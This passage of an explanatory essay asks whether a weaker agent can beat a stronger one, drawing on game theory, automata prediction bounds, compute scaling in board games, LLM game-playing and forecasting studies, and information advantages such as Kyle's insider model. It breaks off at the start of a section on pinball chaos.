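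Forecasting is different because the outcome doesn't usually depend on the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely but tosses a coin to decide whether to say 60% or 80%. If 70% is right, this makes the expected Brier score worse by 0.01. Randomness may help a weaker forecaster win a prize that goes only to the top scorer, but it doesn't help the forecaster do better than a stronger rival over many questions.

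### Which AI models choose to randomise?

In an old Chinese story, the general Tian Ji races his three horses against a king's. The king's fastest horse is slightly faster than Tian Ji's fastest, and the same is true of their second-fastest and slowest horses. Tian Ji runs his slowest horse against the king's fastest, his fastest against the king's second-fastest, and his second-fastest against the king's slowest. He wins two of the three races, but only because he knows the order in which the king's horses will run.

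*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) turns the story into a game for language models. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both players choose an unused horse at the same time. The faster horse wins a point, and a tie gives each player half a point. The safe strategy is to choose at random among the remaining horses. Each of the opponent's horses is then equally likely to meet any of the random player's horses, so the opponent scores 3.5 points out of 7 on average, whatever it does.

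Language models are bad at producing random numbers, so Yang suggested a randomly chosen horse to each model in every round. The model could use or ignore the suggestion, which its opponent couldn't see. This tested whether models would decide to randomise, separately from whether they were able to. Yang classed GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as strong, and GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro as weak. Each pair played ten tournaments under each of three prompts. One included the Tian Ji story and encouraged clever tactics, one gave only the rules, and one stated that random choice was the equilibrium.

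The more capable models won consistently. The weak models were predictable under all three prompts, even when the prompt gave them the answer. Doubao kept playing its fastest horse early and never adapted. The strong models mostly followed the random suggestions when they had the hint and played each other. Against weak models, they stopped randomising and exploited their opponents' habits.

The story prompt sometimes misled strong models too. In one case, o4-mini correctly guessed that random choice was the equilibrium, but then suggested that the best strategy was probably more complicated. Yang also describes a person who kept losing with clever orderings, then started using prime numbers to make random-looking choices. After that, the results were about even.

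In this experiment, the agents that most needed the protection of random play didn't use it, although it carried no penalty and they were told to in one of the prompts. When the strong models stopped randomising, they became predictable, and the weak models failed to take advantage. Ten tournaments are too few to say much about any one pair, and all five models are old by the standards of late 2026. A weak model today might well randomise when told to.

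Doubao's habit was easy to spot. A deterministic player with no obvious habits is harder to exploit, because predicting its next move may take the opponent much more compute than the player uses to choose it.

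## How much more computing power does it take to win?

Game theorists have worked out roughly how much larger a finite automaton, a very simple kind of machine, has to be to outguess a smaller one. A finite automaton is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. Its state determines its next move, and the opponent's move then determines which state it goes to. A machine that plays heads, heads, tails over and over needs three states. A machine that copies the opponent's last move needs two, one for each move it might copy.

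Suppose two players each choose such a machine to play matching pennies for ever, one with at most k states and the other with at most m. The players can choose their machines at random, but the machines make no random choices during the game. There are at most k × m combinations of states, so the machines eventually return to an earlier combination and then repeat the same cycle of moves. The game's result is the average result over that cycle.

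The player with k states could toss a coin k times beforehand and build a machine that plays the results in order, repeatedly. Its first k moves would be unpredictable, but an opponent that remembered them could win every later round. The question is how many states the opponent would need to do this.

### Outguessing a smaller machine

A machine can have many more states than its opponent and still have almost no advantage. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) considers the case where the larger machine's number of states, m, is a polynomial in the smaller machine's, k, such as k² or k³. As both machines grow, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round. In matching pennies that value is zero, so the larger machine's advantage disappears in the limit.

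The larger machine's advantage becomes almost total when it has about 2^k states. Neyman and Spencer (2008) explain in *Complexity and Effective Prediction* that with more than 2.001^k states, the share of rounds it wins approaches 100% as k grows, as if it knew the smaller machine's moves in advance. They proved that with about 1.999^k states it still wins almost every round, but its share stays slightly below 100% however large k gets. If each player has three moves, the threshold rises to 3^k. When they wrote, it was an open problem how much a machine of intermediate size, such as one with 1.5^k states, could gain.

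| States in the smaller machine (k) | k² | k³ | 2^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

These theorems describe what happens as k grows without limit, so they don't give exact requirements for any row of the table. At k = 10, k³ is 1,000 and 2^k is 1,024, so we can't tell from the theorems whether a machine with 1,000 states would gain nothing or almost everything. By k = 50, the two are far apart, at 125,000 and about 10^15.

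Neyman and Spencer's larger machine wins by guessing. It contains a long list of random sequences, each slightly longer than k moves. It plays the first sequence and counts its wins. If it wins nearly every round over some stretch, it repeats that stretch forever. Otherwise, it moves to the next sequence.

Repeating a successful stretch works because the smaller machine has only k states, so in more than k rounds it must return to a state it has already been in. If the larger machine then repeats its moves, the smaller one responds as it did before. A random sequence has about one chance in 2^k of matching k moves in a row, so a list of roughly 2^k sequences is very likely to contain one that works. Keeping count takes up to about 3k² states for each sequence. At k = 10 that is 300 states, which matters a lot for a machine that small but makes no difference in the limit.

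*Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) gives a version of the result for a single fixed machine. For every k, there is a machine that beats every k-state machine in all but finitely many rounds, and its number of states is 2^k times a polynomial in k. No machine with far fewer than 2^k states can do this. Makarov notes that a reviewer pointed out earlier work that had already proved the main results in a more general form.

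### What the automata leave out

The most important omission is that players can't toss coins during the game. If they could, a machine with a single state would break even forever against any opponent, by the minimax theorem. The exponential threshold applies only to players who can randomize only when choosing their machine.

The theorems also don't account for how long the larger machine takes to start winning. With k = 50, working through a list of 10¹⁵ sequences at a million rounds per second would take about 1,800 years. An opponent with unlimited states could learn much faster. Neyman and Spencer cite an earlier result that such an opponent can predict the smaller machine almost perfectly if the game lasts much longer than k log k rounds (about 280 for k = 50). But if the game lasts only k rounds, the smaller machine can break even by using a fresh coin toss for each round.

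Counting states also makes the gap look larger than it would be between real computers. A computer with 50 bits of memory, less than seven bytes, can be in 2⁵⁰ different states. A program facing a machine that repeats the same 50 coin tosses could record them once and then play them back. The tosses are also 50 bits of information, but they count as only 50 states in the model because they are part of the smaller machine's design. A machine that reacts to its opponent's moves would be harder to learn.

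Another omission is the case where one player already knows the other's program. Zhu and Kinzel, in *Anti-Predictable Sequences*, point out that for any prediction algorithm, an algorithm no more complicated can generate a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. It only has to work out what the predictor would predict and do the opposite. A player with a copy of the opponent's prediction program therefore needs only enough compute to run the copy in time, which doesn't have to be more than the opponent has.

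In *The IMP game*, Brand and Dowe (2016) studied matching pennies between programs that can be any size but must always produce an answer. They proved that this game has no equilibrium. Whatever mixture of programs one player chooses from, the other can find a program that wins almost every round.

The winning program contains a list of the opponent's likely programs. It assumes the opponent is using the first one, and moves to the next after each mistake. If the opponent's program is the thousandth on the list, the winning program makes at most about a thousand mistakes and then wins every round. Both players can use this method, so each would want a longer list than the other's.

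### Hibbard's arms race

Winning can also get an agent more compute. Bill Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* describes a contest between an evader and a predictor. In each round, the evader writes a 0 or a 1, and the predictor tries to write the same digit. Both can see all earlier rounds.

Hibbard proved that either side can eventually win every round if it has enough compute. In round n, the predictor runs every possible evader program up to n symbols long, discards those that don't fit the game so far, and guesses the digit that the first remaining program would write next. If the evader stays within a known limit on its running time, the predictor makes only a finite number of mistakes. The evader can use the same method to predict the predictor's guess, then write the opposite digit. Neither side could do this in practice. Hibbard cites an estimate that the universe has performed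 at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history, which is fewer than the number of possible 400-bit programs.

He therefore tested much simpler players, which used lookup tables to learn their opponent's behaviour. They usually started with tables of the same size. A player's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one side eventually got all the table space and kept it. Even a small early lead tends to grow, because a larger table makes the next win more likely.

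When Hibbard made random moves more frequent, neither side could keep everything. A simplified version of the game, in which the players share 20 table entries and each win takes one entry from the loser, shows why. The player with the larger table wins every normal round, but a random round is a coin toss. If 10% of rounds are random, a player with one entry left has about one chance in 340 billion of getting back to ten entries before losing its last one. If 80% are random, its chance is about one in 110. Even after losing its last entry, the player can win one back and try again, so it will eventually draw level.

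The random rounds slow the weaker player's losses enough for luck to reverse them occasionally, but they don't give it an advantage. Hibbard also warns that better programs could learn to predict the pseudorandom numbers in his experiments.

Hibbard thinks that financial markets, business, war and politics all include such contests, and that AI may therefore concentrate power in a small group of people. His experiments assume that winnings immediately turn into better predictions. But a trading firm that makes a profit still has to buy computers and find a use for them, and its rivals can raise money elsewhere. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) discusses his later proposal to measure the intelligence of such players by the opponents they can defeat, specifically by how fast those opponents' running times grow.

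How fast a lead grows depends on how much extra compute improves the chance of winning. Researchers have measured this in board games.

### Compute and playing strength

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play it on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He used AlphaZero, in which a network learns by playing against itself, with a search through possible continuations to improve its moves. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games.

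Ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points in the range between random and perfect play. Jones sums this up as a rule that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. He notes that the same odds hold in a much simpler game, where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. Jones suggests that Hex players may similarly have a pool of strategies that grows with compute, but he says the match could be a coincidence.

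Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, did similar experiments with Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row and rotate part of the board after each move. If Elo ratings rise by the same number of points for each tenfold increase in compute, the expected score depends only on the ratio between the two players' compute:

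expected score = 1 / (1 + (opponent's compute / own compute)^α)

The exponent α is the number of Elo points gained from a tenfold increase in computing power, divided by 400. Neumann and Gros found an α of 0.55 in both of their games and estimated about 1.3 from Jones's data. In the random-number game, α is exactly 1.

| Compute advantage | Connect Four and Pentago | Random-number game | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
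| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 71% |
| 10 to 1 | 78% | 91% | 95% |
| 100 to 1 | 93% | 99% | 99.7% |

An agent needs about 5 times its opponent's compute to score 90% in Hex, and about 54 times in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros don't know why the games differ so much. The games themselves may explain it, or it may be that Jones made his networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros only made theirs wider.

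Winning even 59% of games is enough to win a long match nearly every time. A modest advantage in compute helps far more in these games than in the contest between automata, where an automaton with k³ states does no better in the limit than one with k. The larger automaton has to predict a sequence that was chosen at random, so it can only try possibilities or remember what happened. In Hex, some moves are better than others whatever the opponent does, and a player with more compute finds more of the better moves.

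The less-trained player can make up for some of its disadvantage by searching for longer before each move. On the 9 × 9 board, Jones found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. An agent with a tenth of its opponent's training could therefore match it by searching about 15 times as many positions per move, if the rules allow enough time.

More compute doesn't always help, though. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that in checkers and in Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, larger networks made agents stronger up to a point, but the largest played worse than some smaller ones. Oware agents trained with different settings became stronger still, so the original Oware agents had not reached perfect play.

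Neumann and Gros trace the problem to how often positions occurred in training, because AlphaZero learns common positions best. In Connect Four, the most common positions come near the start. Games of checkers and Oware tend to reach the same few endings, so some late positions are also very common. The larger networks became better at these late positions and worse at earlier ones that matter more to the result.

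### Longer thinking by language models

Language models can also use more compute during a game by writing out more reasoning before each move. Many can be set to low, medium or high reasoning effort. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested models at chess against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. Going from low to medium effort raised a model's score by up to 15 percentage points, and going from low to high raised it by up to 20.

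Much of the improvement seems to come from making fewer blunders, which are moves that cut a player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. OpenAI's o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of its moves at low effort and 4.2% at medium. When three or five copies of o4-mini at low effort proposed moves and another copy chose between them, they played about as well as a single copy at medium effort. But even the strongest model that Kolasani and colleagues rated, o3 at low effort, reached only 758 Elo, slightly above the average player on Chess.com.

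A more organised search can help much more. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a language model trained on several board games. In one version, the model guided a separate search program and evaluated the positions, without a chess engine. In another, the model learned to write out the search itself. Search made the model much stronger, bringing it to chess grandmaster level.

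Ordinary reasoning models may waste a lot of their search. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) held a tournament in which 27 models played four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board. Even so, models that examined more possible moves tended to win more. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B won more often at high effort than at medium, and nothing else about it had changed, so the extra thinking must have been the reason.

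The number of alternatives a model considered for its next move mattered, but once Chen and colleagues took this into account, looking further ahead made no measurable difference. To find out why, they deleted parts of three models' written reasoning and had the models choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns. When they put back only the passages about the move and its immediate consequences, this fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Putting back the deeper analysis as well lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points, so the long sequences of moves and replies that the models wrote out had little effect on their decisions.

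In negotiation, what a model reasons about can matter more than how long it reasons. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models bargain repeatedly over the price of an item that cost the seller 43 and was worth 63 to the buyer. Their method has a model generate five possible replies, simulate the rest of the negotiation for each, and pick the one with the best result. A second model plays the opponent in these simulations, imitating how the opponent behaved in earlier rounds.

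When Qwen3 played the seller, ordinary thinking raised its score by 11.2 points, but it made no clear difference when Qwen3 played the buyer. Simulating the opponent raised its score by 18.5 points as the seller and 10.0 as the buyer. In a second game, about trading resources, ordinary thinking lowered Qwen3's score by 7.2 points when it moved first, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Simulation also takes extra compute, so a player with more compute could use the same method with more candidates. But a player with less compute may do better than one that uses more on thinking that doesn't help.

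The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much more capable, so the effects may now be much larger or smaller.

### When extra compute stops helping

Noughts and crosses ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. It has only 765 different positions, not counting rotations and reflections, so a player with a small lookup table can always at least draw, even against a much more intelligent opponent with a data centre.

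Some language models have needed a surprising amount of computation to get close to perfect play at noughts and crosses. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models against a perfect opponent. GPT-5 mini's moves were optimal 76% of the time at low effort and 92% at high effort, which took about five times as much text per move. GPT-5 nano went from 73% to 88% with about seven times as much. If mistakes were independent, a player making four moves would make no mistakes in 33% of games at GPT-5 mini's lower rate and 72% at its higher rate.

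Some games have a winner even when both sides play perfectly. The first player can always win at Connect Four, and Hex can't end in a draw. If two perfect players take turns going first, each wins half the games. Neumann and Gros's best Connect Four agents came within ten Elo points of a perfect player, so the perfect player could expect to score only about 51% against them. An opponent that steered them toward positions they played badly might score higher.

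The compute needed to reach this ceiling grows quickly with the size of the game. Jones's program learned to play perfectly on a 9 × 9 Hex board in just under three hours on a single graphics card. Each step up in board size took about seven times as much compute. If that continued, an 11 × 11 board would take about six days on the same card, and a 19 × 19 board would take nearly 100,000 years. A weaker agent can therefore catch up on small boards by learning to play perfectly, but on large boards both agents are far from perfect and the one with more compute keeps its advantage.

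Chess is far too large to have been solved, but the best programs play as if they were near the limit of how well it can be played. In results published in 2018, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing 839. Stockfish was clearly the weaker player but avoided defeat in 84.5% of the games. In the 2019 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Stockfish beat the neural-network program Leela Chess Zero by ten wins to nine, with 81 draws. These results fit Friedel's view that chess is essentially a draw.

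So many draws make it hard to tell which engine is better. Suppose one engine wins 3% of games, loses 1% and draws the rest. Its lead grows by an average of one win every 50 games and takes about 400 games to reach two standard deviations. Faster computers make this worse, because both engines make fewer mistakes and so draw more often.

Organisers therefore start many games from unbalanced openings, which give one side, usually White, a large advantage. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, so neither benefits overall. If both engines win with the better side, or both games are drawn, the pair is tied. An engine wins the pair if it wins with the better side and draws with the worse one.

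The best openings for this purpose are on the border between a draw and a win, where a small mistake by either side can change the result. A slightly weaker engine that could draw nearly every game from the normal starting position will lose more often from these openings.

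## Can a better view of the situation beat better reasoning?

Suppose the public evidence gives an event a 50% chance. A perfect reasoner with only that evidence forecasts 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A less capable observer at the scene also has a private signal that is right 80% of the time. If the observer forecasts 80% when the signal indicates yes and 20% when it indicates no, the observer scores 0.04 when the signal is right and 0.64 when it is wrong. The observer's average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, much better than the perfect reasoner's.

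The observer doesn't have to reason well to keep this lead. If a signal is right with probability a, and the observer states confidence c in it, the observer's average score is

a(1 − a) + (c − a)²

The term a(1 − a) comes from the signal's own errors, and (c − a)² comes from misjudging how accurate the signal is. An overconfident observer who says 95% scores about 0.18, and one who treats the signal as certain scores 0.20. Setting c to 50% gives the perfect reasoner's score of 0.25, so the observer wins whenever its confidence is closer to the signal's true accuracy than 50% is. A less accurate signal leaves less room for misjudging it. If the signal is right only 70% of the time, an observer who says 95% scores 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by ignoring the signal and saying 50%.

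A lead this large also shows up quickly. The gap of 0.09 reaches two standard deviations after about 28 independent questions.

### What the observer's actions give away

The lead shrinks if the stronger agent can infer the signal from the observer's behaviour. Suppose the observer moves ships or buys shares because of its signal, and the stronger agent notices before making its forecast. The observer sometimes acts for other reasons, so its actions match its signal with probability r. If the stronger agent bases its forecast on those actions, it is right with probability 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r).

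| How often actions match the signal | How often the inference is right | Stronger agent's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.23 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 |

The stronger agent can at best match an observer who reasons perfectly, but it can beat an overconfident one. If the observer gives a probability of 95%, the stronger agent scores better once the actions match the signal more than about 93% of the time, even though its information is second-hand and the observer has the original.

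The observer could hide its signal by sometimes acting against it. If its actions match the signal only half the time, they reveal nothing, but they are also no better than random choices.

### Blackwell's theorem

In papers from 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision if and only if the second is a garbling of the first, meaning that someone with the first source could reproduce the second by adding random noise. The observer's actions are a garbling of its signal, so for any decision, a perfect reasoner would do at least as well with the signal as with the actions.

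Most pairs of sources can't be ranked like this, because one side has a better view for every purpose only if it could reproduce everything the other side sees. Suppose a radar station gives a warning before every attack but also on half of all quiet days, while a spy reports only half of the attacks but never raises a false alarm. Neither source is a garbling of the other. The radar is better for a country that could not survive a surprise attack, and the spy for one that would start a war over a false alarm.

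The theorem also assumes that the user draws the right conclusions. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example of someone who is worse off with information than without it. An event has even odds, and a bet on it wins 20 if it happens and loses 30 if it doesn't, so the bet is worth taking only if the event's probability is above 60%. A signal either rules the event out or raises its probability to 56%. A perfect reasoner never bets, but a user who overreacts to the encouraging signal and believes the probability is 62.5% will bet each time it appears, losing about 1.9 per bet on average.

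For any user who overreacts, the expected loss has no upper limit across possible decisions. Users who underreact, moving only part of the way from their original estimate to the correct one, never do worse than with no information. But they can do worse with a good source than with a garbled version of it. In Whitmeyer's example, the user moves halfway. The better source gives probabilities of 0, 62.5% and 87.5%, equally often, and the user wrongly refuses the bet at 62.5%. The garbled source merges the two higher probabilities into 75%, and the user bets whenever it reports 75%. The user's average payoff is 4.6 with the better source and 5 with the garbled one.

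Whitmeyer proved that, with one narrow exception, every systematic distortion of the correct probabilities has this problem for some pair of sources. A weaker agent is therefore not guaranteed to benefit from private information. An agent that doubts its own reasoning is safer reacting too little to such information than too much.

### Kyle's informed trader

Blackwell's theorem covers a single decision-maker whom nobody is watching, whereas *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models what happens when others are. An insider knows what an asset will turn out to be worth, and noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the total of all the orders, so they can't tell which came from the insider. They set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value given that total.

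Let p₀ be the expected value before trading, v the true value, σ_v the standard deviation of the value, and σ_u the standard deviation of the noise traders' total order. Kyle showed that with a single round of trading, the equilibrium is

insider's order = (σ_u / σ_v) × (v − p₀)

price = p₀ + (σ_v / 2σ_u) × total order

insider's average profit = ½ × σ_v × σ_u

For example, suppose the expected value is $100, with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. If the true value is $110, the insider buys 1,000 shares. This pushes the price to $105 on average, for a profit of $5,000. An order for 2,000 shares would push the price to $110 and leave no profit.

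After one round of trading, the price reflects half of the insider's information, meaning that the variance of the market's error has fallen by half. With many rounds, the insider trades gradually to avoid moving the price too fast. If trading is continuous, the price reflects all of the information by the end.

The market makers are like the perfect reasoner without a signal. They break even because they recover from the noise traders what they lose to the insider. The insider's profit therefore comes from the noise traders, and it doubles if the amount of noise doubles. In a contest between two agents, there may be no third party to conceal the informed agent's moves or to profit from.

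Kyle's insider has to use the information before a known date, when everyone will learn the asset's value. *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* considers an announcement that could come at any time. The insider then has no fixed deadline, so it isn't obvious that the price will ever fully reflect the information.

### Suspected insiders on prediction markets

On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that prosecutors have charged a soldier who allegedly bet $33,000 that Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro would be captured, and ended up with more than $400,000. If each contract paid a dollar, the average price was about eight cents, so traders overall considered the capture unlikely. Someone who knew of the plan could have made a better prediction than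 the market without any skill at forecasting.

Other cases involve corporate and political secrets. A KPMG employee reportedly faces charges over bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*, 2026). In October 2026, the exchange Kalshi was examining a handful of small long-shot bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary (ABC 10 News San Diego, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary*, 2026). Under Kyle's model, an insider would place small bets like these in a market with little other trading.

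Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders, as Stephanie (2026) reports in *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*. Unlike Kyle's market makers, an exchange can look at individual accounts. The risk of prosecution also makes inside information less valuable to anyone who obeys the law or fears getting caught.

These are suspicions and charges, not convictions. They also came to light because the bets won, so they are poor evidence of how often inside information pays off.

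### Games with hidden information

In 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar was an early, much-debated test of whether a better view wins games. It played StarCraft II, a real-time war game in which players see enemy units only when their own units are near enough. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes two matches from December 2018, in which the program beat the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each. Human players must move a camera around the map, but AlphaStar could observe every visible unit at once, though not hidden ones. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) compares this to zooming out as far as possible.

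DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in an exhibition game. That single game is weak evidence that AlphaStar had won earlier because of its better view, since the new version had trained for only seven days and MaNa had already played five games against earlier versions. In DeepMind's internal tests, the camera version was almost as strong as one with the full view. That October, DeepMind (2019) reported that a later version, with a camera and stricter limits on its actions, had reached Grandmaster level. The wider view probably helped, but the program could play at a very high level without it.

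More recent programs have become very good at working out what they can't see. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a program that reached the level of human experts without searching ahead. Top human players were still better than DeepNash.

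*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stronger program, Ataraxos. One of its neural networks learned from self-play to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to generate likely arrangements of those pieces, tries possible moves against them, and shifts its choice towards the moves that do best. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Niemeijer could study Ataraxos between games, but the program did not adapt to him. Training cost a few thousand dollars, compared with millions for earlier industrial efforts.

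In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares that their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that lists every position consistent with what it has seen, often up to a million. The program samples a few hundred of these and looks for good moves, taking into account what the opponent might know, which allows it to bluff. Obscuro won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human and 97 of 100 against other players.

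Obscuro chooses at random among at most three moves, and only when it calculates that this is safe. It scored 70% against a version without these limits, so a player can randomise too much even in a game that requires unpredictability. Extra thinking time helped less and less. Doubling it from 1/16 to 1/8 of a second per move gave a score of 56%, but doubling it from 8 to 16 seconds gave only 52%. In total, 256 times as much thinking time added about 240 Elo points, for an expected score of 80%.

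Hidden information gives weak players some extra chances. Zhang and Sandholm point out that even a perfect Fog of War chess player would occasionally lose to someone moving at random, because the king can be attacked from an unseen square. Such losses are rare enough that Obscuro won 1,000 games in a row against a random player.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid reported similar success in a real-time strategy game with hidden information. Their program beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

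In all of these recent games, both sides had the same kind of view, and each knew things the other didn't. The results therefore don't show how much better a view a weaker player would need to win. They do suggest that hiding information equally from both sides won't keep the weaker player from losing, because the stronger player is also better at working out what is hidden.

### Giving the same model more news

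Forecasting experiments can change the information a model gets without changing the model. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested a forecasting system on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about real events, with and without news searches and market prices. The table shows the system's Brier scores.

| | No search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|
| Without market prices | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| With market prices | 0.103 | 0.075 |

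Searching improved the score by about 0.03 in both cases, ten times the 0.003 gap between the AI system and the median superforecaster mentioned earlier. But the weakest search method, which used a poorer search service and didn't let the model refine its queries, did about as well as no search.

In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models access to dated news articles about 230 past events. The news improved every model's Brier score, but every model still did worse than the market. The average score with news improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's lifetime to 0.606 in the last third, while forecasts without news did not improve. (Most of the events had more than two possible outcomes, so these scores aren't comparable with the others in this section.)

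A capable model can also become less accurate if it keeps reasoning without new facts. *FutureSim* (2026) had GPT 5.5 forecast events day by day. When the news stopped on the first day, the model kept raising its confidence in its earlier predictions until it did worse than a simple baseline. It did much better with fresh news and repeated searches.

*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) compares the effects of information and reasoning most directly. Every two days, the researchers recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions on prediction markets. Once the outcomes were known, they gave the same saved results to four language models. Switching the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Where models were furthest behind the market, missing public information accounted for nearly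 three times as much of the gap as misreading it did.

So a weaker model with a better search service could probably beat a stronger model with a worse one, at least among these four. A wider range of models might have produced a wider range of scores. Tao and colleagues also repeated their searches after the outcomes were known. For up to 92% of the questions, the results almost revealed the answer, even with date filters. Experiments that search the web after the event could therefore make searching look more useful than it is.

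### Superforecasters and classified information

A well-known claim seems to show that good reasoning can beat secret information. In the early 2010s, thousands of volunteers joined the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the best of them had predicted world events 30% more accurately than people with classified information.

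*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a forum post by a research consultancy, argues that the evidence is weaker than that. The study behind the claim compared a prediction market for intelligence analysts with various ways of combining the volunteers' forecasts. The best method scored 0.15 and the analysts' market scored 0.23 (lower is better), a difference of about 35%. But that method gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1. The researchers also picked it after seeing the results, although several other methods came within 2% of it.

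When the volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market, so much of the 35% seems to come from how the forecasts were combined. The study also didn't test superforecasters on their own, as a representative of Good Judgment later confirmed. The winning method used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters.

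It is also unclear how useful the classified information was. A commenter on the post said the analysts may have been forecasting outside their specialities, for example an expert on the Horn of Africa predicting the price of the rouble. The commenter also cited experiments in which people gave information more weight because it was secret. This would be the overreaction in Whitmeyer's example.

The comparison shows that a group without access to secret information can compete with one that has it, if the first group combines its forecasts well, but not that reasoning can make up for not having a secret that settles the question. According to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment admits that superforecasters don't add much when little public information is available, such as when leaders base decisions on classified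 data.

### When an observation stays local

An observation is most likely to remain an advantage if the observer can act on it before others infer it. Kyle's insider reveals half of its information in a single round of trading, but only after it has bought the shares. In a contest that depends on the first move, the stronger agent may infer the observation too late to respond. But if the observer uses the same source repeatedly, the stronger agent has many chances to learn what the observer's actions mean.

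Secrecy can protect information for much longer. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, argues that AI systems will often lack the data they need about closed countries such as North Korea, and that opponents will feed them false information. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, cites the Cuban missile crisis. The United States stopped flying spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, reasoning that it had never done anything like that before. A better reasoner might have been less confident, but could hardly have been sure the missiles were there without photographs.

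Distance and jamming can also keep information local. Suppose a large model in a distant data centre competes with a small model that runs on a drone or inside a company's network. If someone cuts the large model's connection, it lacks current information, like GPT 5.5 without fresh news, while the small model still receives it. The same can happen with data from battlefield sensors. The stronger side could respond by running its own small model there, and then neither side would have the better view.

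Information that is for sale is a poor basis for a lasting advantage. The four search services in Tao and colleagues' experiment returned largely different pages, but a stronger agent with enough money could subscribe to all of them. The stronger agent might also be willing to pay more for information because it can gain more from it. In the example at the start of this section, the signal improves a perfect reasoner's Brier score by 0.09, but that of an observer who says 95% by only 0.07.

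A stronger agent might also bribe an employee or break into the observer's sensors. A plan that exists only in the weaker agent's memory is harder to steal. But the weaker agent eventually has to act on it, and programs like Ataraxos are good at inferring hidden information from an opponent's moves.

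## Do limits on prediction level the contest?

A stronger agent has no advantage on a question that nobody can answer. Chaotic systems often produce such questions, because any small error in measuring their initial state grows exponentially until it makes the forecast useless. If such unpredictable events decide the outcomes of most conflicts and long-range forecasts, a stronger agent may have little advantage in either.

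### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a post for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Heninger calculated how fast the errors grow in a simplified pinball machine. A ball bounces without friction between three disks, which have a radius of 2 cm and stand 5 cm apart in a triangle.

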